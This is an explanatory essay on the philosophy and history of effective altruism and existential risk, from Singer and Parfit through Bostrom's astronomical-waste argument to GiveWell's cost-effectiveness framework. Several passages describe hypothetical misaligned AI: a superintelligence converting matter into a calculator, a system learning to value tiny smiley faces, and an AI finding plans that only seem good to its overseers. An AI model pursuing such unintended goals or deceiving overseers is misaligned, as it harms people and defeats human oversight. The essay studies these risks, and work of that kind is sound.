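# Effective altruism and existential risk from advanced technology

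## What effective altruists claim and what they mean by existential risk

Effective altruism is the project of finding out how to benefit others as much as possible with given resources, and acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement of people who pursue this project. They disagree about where money or a career would do the most good. Some pay for malaria nets, some campaign to get hens out of cages, and many now give top priority to preventing human extinction, especially from artificial intelligence. Giving extinction top priority requires moral and factual premises beyond the idea of effective altruism itself, and most disputes about that priority are about one of those premises.

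### The definition and its commitments

The name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people voted for it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. They did not adopt a definition then, but one of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, later led the drafting of the Centre's definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more exact version in two parts. The first is research, which uses evidence and careful argument to find out how a fixed amount of money or time can do the most good. The second is practice, which uses the findings to try to improve the world. MacAskill compares defining the term to engineering rather than to making a discovery about morality, because he wanted a concept that matched what members of the movement already did and that people of many moral outlooks could use.

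The definition is maximising only in a restricted sense. It concerns how well people use the resources they have set aside for doing good, and does not require them to set aside more. Someone who gives £100 a year and chooses the recipient very carefully is maximising in this sense.

It also requires relying on evidence, which MacAskill understands broadly. He counts surveys, theoretical models and plain argument as well as randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments at random. Critics have sometimes taken effective altruists to trust only these trials, but as MacAskill points out, nobody can run one to find the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries.

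Effective altruism is also impartial. Its working assumption is that doing good means promoting wellbeing, and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. MacAskill states the impartiality condition formally. Suppose two possible worlds contain exactly the same people, finite in number. If one can pair the people of the first world one-to-one with the people of the second so that the members of each pair have the same wellbeing, the two worlds are equally good. For example, a world in which Ana's wellbeing is 9 and Ben's is 4 is exactly as good as one in which Ana's is 4 and Ben's is 9. This rules out giving extra weight to one's compatriots. The condition does not cover comparisons between worlds with different numbers of people, which are needed to judge how bad extinction would be.

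Finally, effective altruists will consider any cause and choose among causes by how much good they can do. An introductory essay from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, *Effective Altruism*, defends this with the case of a volunteer doctor on her last day in a poor country's hospital. She can either operate on an elderly man with prostate cancer or treat two children for malaria, and whoever she treats will live. The essay argues that a personal attachment to the fight against prostate cancer would not justify choosing the man. It adds that such attachments have no natural boundary, since a relative's death from the disease could equally be a reason to fight all cancers, or only cancers in people over 70. On this view, donors may still give to a cause they love, but the gift does not fulfill their duty to help. To compare causes, effective altruists commonly ask how large a problem is,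 how many resources already go to it, and how easily additional resources would lead to progress.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition of effective altruism commits its adherents to less than utilitarianism, the theory that one must always do whatever produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, although critics often equate the two. It leaves room for rights that one may not violate even for a good end, for giving more weight to benefits to the worst off, and for the view that things other than wellbeing have value. Brian Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, illustrates the point about rights by noting that a person can hold that strangers abroad matter as much as compatriots and also that she must not steal from her rich neighbour to help them. The critics have a better case about the movement's members. In a 2017 survey of effective altruists, 52.8 per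 cent said they leaned towards utilitarianism, though the respondents had selected themselves.

The definition does not name a cause or specify how much anyone must give. Philosophers sympathetic to the movement disagree over whether it should include at least some obligation to give.

MacAskill has several reasons for leaving obligation out of the definition of effective altruism. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed including any clause about sacrifice and 12.5 per cent favoured one. Members were divided. Of the 1,843 who answered the 2017 survey, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. A definition without an obligation is also open to more people. Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, tried the language of both obligation and opportunity and got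 more pledges with opportunity, although MacAskill describes that evidence as anecdotal.

According to Berkey, by contrast, effective altruists believe that people's needs give everyone strong reasons to help, that those needs matter equally wherever people live, and that evidence should guide the help. He argues that anyone who takes the equal importance of everyone's needs seriously must accept that well-off people owe strangers something, whether or not they feel inclined to give. He tests this argument against two philosophers who want to leave out the obligation. One of them, Dillon Bowen, treats effective altruism as a way to correct bias. He argues that most people would, on reflection, prefer their gifts to do more good, and that effective altruism helps them act on that preference. Berkey replies that some donors really do prefer to give to an opera house, and that Bowen's view gives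 no grounds for criticizing them.

Theron Pummer holds that people may give nothing, but that it is wrong to choose a much worse option when a better one costs the giver no more. Berkey replies that if I may keep my money to improve my golf because giving it up would be a cost to me, then I may also send it to a less effective charity that I love, since giving up that charity would be a cost too. Pummer's principle then applies only to people who do not much care where their money goes, such as those who respond to a well-made television advertisement. Yet effective altruists also criticise opera donors and rich people who give nothing. Berkey adds that a movement whose members think its values are optional looks more like a club, and he doubts that anyone in the civil rights movement thought its values were optional. In his view, a multi-millionaire who gives away 0.1 per cent of her income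 is not an effective altruist, however effective the charities she chooses, but people may reasonably disagree about how far family and personal projects can limit what one owes.

Berkey's argument is stronger as an account of what committed members believe than as a reason to include that belief in the definition. One can think that helping is a duty and still use "effective altruism" as the name for doing it well, as *Effective Altruism* does. The essay calls effective altruism a project and argues separately that most people in rich countries who are middle-class or better off have a duty to make helping others a large part of their lives, and to help where it does the most good, without violating anyone's rights. The dispute makes little difference to the choice between causes. It affects whether an effective altruist can tell a donor who has heard the case for preventing extinction and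 still prefers to give to the opera that she is doing wrong, or only that she could do more good.

### Existential risk

The other central concept, existential risk, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted risks in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they affect and how badly. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a country or a people, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer affects all of humanity but is endurable. Bostrom used "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

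Whether an event counts as an existential risk depends on the best estimate of its probability available at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not rule it out at the time.

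In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent. One such future is "a world without humans", or extinction. A terrorist could cause it by releasing an engineered virus that spread for a long time before it became apparent and then killed almost everyone it infected, a possibility Bostrom listed in 2002.

Another is a world without civilisation, which Ord calls unrecoverable collapse. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives on at subsistence level and advanced technology never re-emerges. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, such a collapse must be worldwide and irreversible. If humanity rebuilds, the event was a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

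Civilisation might also survive in a permanently terrible form, an unrecoverable dystopia. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. After thousands of years, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime's takeover had already done most of the harm.

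Bostrom's category of existential risk is wider than Ord's examples suggest. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) includes any future in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest technological capacity it could have reached. A peaceful and comfortable society that permanently stopped developing would qualify, though many people would not call that a catastrophe. Extinction raises fewer doubts of this kind, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise writers to say "extinction risk" wherever the plainer term will do. Greaves adds that the concern is premature extinction, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will cease to support life.

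### Expected value

Effective altruists often have to compare a sure benefit with a small chance of a large one. They usually do this by calculating expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health programme will certainly save 100 lives, and for the same money a research programme has a 1 per cent chance of saving 20,000 and will otherwise save nobody. The expected value of the health programme is 100 lives, and that of the research programme is 0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 200 lives. Someone who maximises expected value would fund the research, despite the 99 per cent chance that it saves nobody.

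Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the same idea to revise the definition of existential catastrophe. If the totalitarian regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape and humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so on Bostrom's wording it is unclear whether an existential catastrophe happened. They propose to count any event that destroys a large fraction of expected value as an existential catastrophe. Say that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5 per cent. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5, so it is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If people then lose that chance, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe.

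Bostrom's 2013 paper applies expected value to extinction. If the earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The arithmetic is correct, but whether it should guide anyone's giving depends on the estimates used in it.

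### From the core claims to "prevent extinction first"

Bostrom openly states several of his moral assumptions and says he has simplified them. Greaves explains why others reject some of them. The argument from impartial maximising to prioritising the prevention of extinction needs something like the following premises.

1. A person's wellbeing counts the same whenever that person lives.
2. It is a loss if people who would have had good lives never come to exist. The total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, implies this. The person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only for particular people, denies it.
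3. The future that extinction would cut off would hold more good than bad. People who give the relief of suffering strong priority over happiness may doubt this, as may those who think that humans do other animals more harm than humanity's survival is worth.
4. If humanity avoids extinction, that future could be very long or very populous.
5. The probability of extinction in the coming decades or century is large enough to matter.
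6. Extra money or work can reduce that probability, and by enough to do more good than the same resources would do elsewhere.
7. The gain lasts: humanity does not escape one danger only to die of another soon afterwards.
8. Expected value is the right guide to action even when the probabilities are tiny and rest on judgement.

Premises 1, 2 and 8 are philosophical, 4 to 7 are mainly factual, and 3 is a mixture. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, relies heavily on premises 1, 2 and 4 together.

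Premise 6 is easy to overlook because people tend to focus on the size of a danger and neglect what anyone can do about it. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that, other things being equal, a risk is more serious if human action can significantly change its probability. If extinction were certain and unavoidable, it would be the worst possible prospect, but donating to prevent it would be useless.

A person can give priority to preventing extinction without accepting every premise on the list. Someone who thinks the danger is large and near can appeal to the deaths of people now alive, and premises 2 and 4 then matter much less. Someone who rejects premise 2 can still care about existential risk, because it includes outcomes such as permanent tyranny, under which people would still exist and suffer. Greaves expects that many people who do not think extinction very bad would consider such a tyranny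 a catastrophe.

### Causes and organisations

Most of the movement's effort goes to a few cause areas. In global health and development, effective altruists pay for such things as bednets, preventive malaria drugs and cash transfers to very poor people. In farm animal welfare, they campaign against the worst conditions in factory farms, often by pressing retailers and restaurant chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Work on existential risk covers engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI, including misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. Some members also work on immigration, criminal justice, voting systems or research into which causes deserve priority.

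The movement's organisations have different roles. GiveWell assesses charities that help the global poor, and Animal Charity Evaluators does the same for charities that help animals. Giving What We Can collects pledges, while 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good through their careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement as a whole. Research institutes such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (now closed) have studied threats to humanity and advised governments. The largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2017 it spent 42 per cent of its grant money on global health and development and 15 per cent on risks from advanced AI.

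## 1972 to 2011: Charity evaluation and the study of extinction begin separately

Effective altruism grew out of two bodies of work. One was about how much people in rich countries ought to give to the poor, and which charities use the money best. The other was about how humanity might die out and how bad that would be. The two developed largely apart until about 2009, when a few people in Oxford began to work on both.

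### Singer's argument for giving

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but donors had given a total of about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous donors, had given £14.75 million, while its share of the Concorde airliner's unrecoverable development costs already exceeded £275 million.

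The Australian philosopher Peter Singer thought that individuals as well as governments were doing wrong by giving so little. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued roughly as follows.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
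3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on much less important things.

It follows that they ought to give the money, and that keeping it is wrong, not merely ungenerous. Singer took premise 1 as given and thought the facts behind premise 3 were beyond dispute. He supported premise 2 with the example of a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy, because that is trivial compared with the child's death. The study guide *Peter Singer's ‘Famine, Affluence, and Morality’* treats the example as a reason to reject the objection that morality only forbids doing harm and never requires anyone to help, since that would allow the man to walk on.

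Unlike the child in the pond, the refugees were far away, and millions of other people could have helped them. Singer argued that neither difference matters. Distance used to be a practical reason to help one's neighbours first, because it was hard to know what strangers abroad needed or to get it to them. By 1971 relief organisations had people on the spot who could direct a donation to a refugee almost as well as the donor could help someone on her own street. The other possible helpers are no excuse either, because a man at the pond would still have to save the child if several bystanders were also watching. Singer also considered the argument that if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. He replied that this would hold only if everyone else did give £5. Since they do not, a person who gives more prevents more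 suffering.

Premise 2 requires people to keep giving until giving another pound would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them almost as poor as the refugees. Singer accepted this, but he also offered a weaker principle, under which people must prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. He thought even this would rule out buying new clothes just to look well dressed.

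The philosopher John Arthur objected that people could regard dressing well as morally significant without being obviously irrational. Singer conceded in a later postscript that the weaker principle made the duty too easy to avoid. He did not accept Arthur's further claim that people may give their own interests extra weight simply because those interests are theirs, since he thought moral judgments had to be impartial. If people are allowed to give their own interests some extra weight, they must still save the child, but they can stop giving long before they are poor.

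Some people objected to famine relief on the grounds that feeding the hungry only postpones starvation while populations keep growing. Singer replied that anyone convinced of this should pay for population control instead, and he wrote in the postscript that aid "should be of whatever type is most effective". His argument gave people a reason to donate but little help in choosing a charity.

### GiveWell and Giving What We Can

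Eight friends who worked in finance had trouble deciding where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, charities rarely published useful information about whether their work succeeded, and private foundations refused to share what they had learned. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and started GiveWell to do the research full time.

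In Oxford, Toby Ord came to the same problem through moral philosophy. As an undergraduate he often argued about ethics, and friends would ask why, if he believed what he said, he didn't give all his money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that his position was absurd, but he came to think the suggestion was sensible. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he calculated that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If he lived modestly on an academic salary, he could pay to cure about 42,000 people over his life, which implies donations of about £1 million.

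Ord launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Within a year it had 64 members, who by the organization's count had pledged $21 million, an average of about $330,000 each.

Ord cared so much about the choice of charity because health programmes differ widely in what they achieve for the same money. Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, supported this with estimates from a standard reference work on health spending in poor countries. The estimates are in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived with a disability. Across the 108 programmes that Ord compared, $1,000 saved between 0.02 and 300 DALYs, with a median of 5. The least effective per dollar was treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often affects people with AIDS. Educating people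 at high risk of HIV did about 1,400 times as much good for the same money, and the best programmes for other diseases did up to ten times as much as that.

On these figures, a person who gives a tenth of her income to the best programme does six times as much good as someone with the same income who gives all of it to the median one. People who accepted Singer's conclusion could therefore do more good by choosing a better programme than by giving more money.

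A commenter on *Giving what we can*, an episode of the podcast Development Drums in which Ord listed the costs of different AIDS programmes, objected that such lists treat programmes as comparable when they differ in other respects. The top entry in a long list of uncertain estimates is also likely to be too high. But the best estimate in the table was 60 times the median, so the choice would still matter unless the errors were very large.

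All of this work was about people who needed help, and none of it implied that humanity's survival should come first. Singer also left room for the view that making others as happy as possible is good but not required. A special concern with extinction requires a further reason to care whether future people exist at all.

### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, gave such a reason in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book mostly about other subjects. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The second is worse than the first, and the third is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater.

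Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. The death tolls support this view, since in a world of five billion people the first war would kill 4.95 billion, and killing the survivors as well would add only 50 million. Parfit nevertheless thought that the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone was "very much greater". Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If the whole of that possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. A war that killed everyone would prevent the rest of that history.

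Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors of the smaller war eventually rebuilding civilisation. If they never did, that war would already have destroyed much of what he wanted to protect.

Parfit thought that people with very different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that future people would have had. Others see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They could agree because the greatest achievements of these kinds are probably still to come. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics without religion, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

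Parfit himself rejected the total view because it implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. He looked for a theory that avoided this result and admitted that he had not found one. One theory he considered and abandoned capped the value of having more happy people in any one period. Even with such a cap, extinction could be a huge loss, because people in later centuries would add value of their own.

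### Bostrom's research subject

Parfit's comparison concerns how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is or what anyone could do about it. In March 2002 Bostrom, then at Yale, published a survey of those questions along with his definition of existential risk. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He thought they neglected the subject partly because it was speculative and depressing, and because many of the worst dangers would come from technologies that did not exist yet. Societies had learned to manage epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, which would not work for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from it.

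Bostrom also ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus, and asteroids came much lower. To illustrate the danger from AI, he imagined people asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Even so, Bostrom thought it would be good to get superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers at some point and it could help with other risks, especially those from nanotechnology.

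He wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this his subjective opinion and did not derive it from a model or attach a time limit to it, so the estimate is weak evidence about the size of the danger. His case for research did not depend on so high a figure, since he thought even a probability of about 1 per cent would justify serious attention. For moral decisions he proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

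In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers could work on these questions full time.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had already given a more precise argument for putting existential risk first. He began by asking what humanity loses if it is slower to settle other parts of the universe. Stars are burning now, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, in two ways.

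One estimate assumes that future people are biological. The supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and Bostrom supposed that each could support about 10<sup>10</sup> people, for a total of 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, dividing the total by that number shows that more than 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) potential lives are lost for each second of delay.

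The other assumes that computers can run human minds. Bostrom took an estimate that a civilisation could get 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second from each star, and multiplied it by the number of stars in the supercluster to get 10<sup>55</sup>. Running a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> minds at a time. The loss is then about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives per second.

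Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as much happiness as possible should put preventing extinction ahead of speeding up technology. By these numbers, settling the stars one second sooner would create at least ten trillion lives, which no ordinary charity could match. But humanity might never settle the stars, and extinction would prevent all of those future lives, not just the ones lost during a delay. The lives lost to a delay are a small share of the total, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades.

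Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling the universe. If a settled universe produces value at a steady rate for one billion years, raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of a billion years, or 10 million years. A longer future makes the figure larger. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay would be worth accepting if it cut the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. He concluded that utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness should treat reducing existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four".

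The number of lives each star could support cancels out of this exchange rate, because delay and extinction lose lives at the same rate whether a star supports ten billion people or vastly more digital minds. The exchange rate does depend on the length of the future and on the assumption that the reduction in risk is lasting. If humanity escaped one catastrophe but died out in another a thousand years later, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten years of delay rather than 10 million.

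Bostrom thought his conclusion would hold even if happiness counted somewhat less when it came later or when many other people were already happy. He claimed that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. This claim relies on applying expected value to very small probabilities, which critics later disputed. Bostrom does not identify in the paper anything a donor could pay for that would reduce the risk by a percentage point, or by a millionth of one.

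Bostrom then considered people who hold a person-affecting view rather than the total view. For them, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this put it on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so such a person might do more good by working either on preventing extinction or on those problems.

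He added that some people already alive might survive long enough to enjoy the settled universe, if technology stopped ageing in their lifetimes. He thought forecasts of technology were too unreliable to justify giving this a probability below about 1 per cent. If the benefit to those people could be astronomically large, extinction would again be an overwhelming loss. But they could also miss the benefit by dying of old age, so someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed. This part of the argument is weaker, because the unreliability of forecasts is a reason not to rule out such a breakthrough but does not show that the chance is 1 per cent rather than a hundredth of that.

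### Yudkowsky and the rationalists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, also wanted at first to bring about superintelligent AI as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He soon decided that superintelligent AI could be disastrous unless its makers worked out beforehand how to give it good goals. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he argued that people wrongly expect machines to share human motives. An AI would not by default have the selfishness and resentment that evolution gave humans, but it would not be kind by default either.

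He developed the point in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom co-edited. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training AI systems to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then making that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky replied that such a system might learn to value smiling faces instead, and eventually fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Its makers might not notice the mistake in time, because while the system was weak, the easiest way to get smiles would be to please people, and it would seem to work. This was a thought experiment, not evidence about any real system, but it gave a reason why an AI could be dangerous even if neither it nor its owner was malicious.

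Yudkowsky also wrote hundreds of essays on how people reason badly and how they could do better. He published them on Overcoming Bias, a blog he and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and then on LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. The readers who gathered there became known as the rationalist community. Like the people around GiveWell, they wanted evidence and careful reasoning to guide decisions, but many also worried about misaligned AI.

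Some people in these circles had already compared donating to AI work with donating to other charities. In January 2003 a user called Anand wrote an entry titled "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. Anand praised giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation, but thought the same money would do more lasting good if it funded work on the "singularity", the expected arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, but later declined credit for coining it.

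### A shared name

The name "effective altruism" came into general use through an administrative decision in Oxford. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly launched 80,000 Hours, which extended the idea behind Giving What We Can from donations to whole careers. The two groups wanted to hire staff, so they decided to form an umbrella charity. They also needed a word for the people involved, who had been jokingly calling themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders".

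MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, listed the candidates for the charity's name, including the Rational Altruist Community, the Evidence-based Charity Association and the Effective Utilitarian Community. The Centre for Effective Altruism won the vote by a clear margin. The post dates the vote to 5 December 2011, two days later than his 2019 paper does. The founders meant the Centre to be only a legal entity with no public presence, and MacAskill thought the idea of effective altruism was too abstract to catch on.

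Several people connected the charity work with the study of extinction. Ord ran Giving What We Can and also held a fellowship in Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed. Nick Beckstead, another of the seventeen voters, was a philosopher who would soon publish a thesis on the importance of the far future. Ord, MacAskill and two other voters had been members of Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Carl Shulman, who wrote about risks from AI, had also been a member. Parfit also supported both causes. The EA Forum entry *Derek Parfit* credits his comparison with leading many effective altruists to work on extinction. But at a Giving What We Can event in 2015, he said that the suffering and early deaths of the world's poorest people were probably the greatest moral problem rich people would face.

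In 2011 these links were still mostly between individuals. Three months after the vote, Jeff Kaufman (2012) was still asking what to call the movement in *A Name for a Movement?*, and leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". He named GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours among its members, but no organisation devoted to preventing extinction.

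## 2012 to 2017: Preventing extinction becomes a cause area

GiveWell built its reputation by recommending charities whose programmes other people had already tested. No charity working to prevent extinction could meet that standard, because nobody can measure whether a donation prevented one. In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project that would consider any way of giving in any field. Supporters of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's AI organisation, kept asking Holden Karnofsky to evaluate it. In 2012 he explained at length why he would not recommend the institute, but by 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger from AI and was directing large grants towards reducing it.

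### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky had known the Institute's ideas since 2007. When GiveWell (2010) announced that he would attend the Singularity Summit, the Institute's conference, he wrote that he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors but was open to changing his mind. In an interview with its staff that GiveWell (2011) published, he agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one would be "astronomically beneficial" if it came first, but he doubted the Institute's plan.

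The Institute planned to work out how to give a superintelligent AI good goals before anyone built one, which it thought might happen within 20 to 100 years. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky argued that this would probably fail even if the Institute did everything it hoped to do. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the Institute wrote a formal argument that its AI was safe, had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument, and then switched the AI on. Cryptographers have spent decades proving systems secure, and they still find errors in the proofs or in the definition of "secure". Complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, which this plan did not allow.

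He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure and reports the result to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. *Tools versus agents*, a post about his distinction, gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but a tool would show both to its users, who could reject the first. Karnofsky believed that most software already worked as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people design a safe agent later.

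His remaining objection was that the Institute's scenario was too specific. He argued that specialised programs already outperformed humans in some fields, and that they might change the world so much before general superintelligence arrived that a theory from 2012 would be useless. He had made the same point in a discussion of the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky said that some of the Institute's work was like designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

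Much of the 2012 post was about the Institute as an organisation. The Institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803, or 22 per cent of that year's budget, to theft. Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a big enough promised prize outweighs any improbability, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too. He still considered reducing the risk of extinction a promising cause, and suggested that donors committed to it put their money in a fund for future grants rather than give to the Institute.

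Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft and largely accepted the complaints about the Institute's past competence, but he and Yudkowsky did not accept the argument about tools. Yudkowsky replied that a tool could be dangerous because people would often have to take its advice on trust. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody could confirm this by reading the sequence. Programmers could instruct it to prefer plans that people understand and approve of, but then it might find plans that only seem good to them. Designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. He added that plenty of software already acts without asking anyone because waiting for a human is too slow, such as stability control in cars and trading programs that place orders in microseconds.

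Muehlhauser replied that even if six competing teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had already addressed this in his post, arguing that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to win a race would not slow down to apply the Institute's theory either, so security measures would be needed to prevent the release. That is a good objection to the Institute's plan, but it also implies that the existence of a safer design would not by itself make people safe.

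### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It needed a way to choose between causes that had no measured results in common, and from 2013 to 2015 it compared them by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Many effective altruists call importance "scale". Owen Cotton-Barratt and 80,000 Hours helped to turn these criteria into a formula for the good that an extra dollar does:

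good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three ratios on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. The last ratio is larger for a neglected problem because a given sum increases a small budget by a larger percentage. A million dollars adds 10 per cent to a budget of $10 million and 0.1 per cent to a budget of $1 billion.

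In the following illustrative comparison, the malaria figures are rounded from realistic ones and the extinction figures are invented. Suppose malaria kills 600,000 people a year, the world spends $3 billion a year fighting it, and 1 per cent more money would prevent 1 per cent of the deaths. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic or an AI system will kill all eight billion people, which is 80 million deaths in expectation. Finally, suppose the world plans to spend $1 billion in total on preventing this, and 1 per cent more money would remove 0.1 per cent of the risk.

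| | Malaria | Extinction by pandemic or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 6,000 | 800,000 |
| Tractability: % of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % increase in resources from $1 million | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| Expected lives saved by $1 million | 200 | 8,000 |

By this estimate, preventing extinction is 40 times more cost-effective than fighting malaria, but the lower spending on it accounts for only a factor of three. The result depends mostly on the probability of the catastrophe and on how much of the risk extra money removes. If 1 per cent more money removed 0.001 per cent of the risk instead of 0.1 per cent, a million dollars would save 80 lives in expectation, fewer than if it were spent on malaria. Malaria would also be the better choice if the chance of catastrophe were 0.01 per cent. Researchers can estimate the tractability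 of malaria from bednet trials, but they have no comparable evidence for extinction.

If future people also count, then on Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction would save 10<sup>10</sup> lives in expectation. Even if the work were a million times less tractable, it would still save 50 times as many lives as the same money spent fighting malaria. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live can therefore choose between the two using very bad estimates, which would not be good enough for someone who counts only people now alive.

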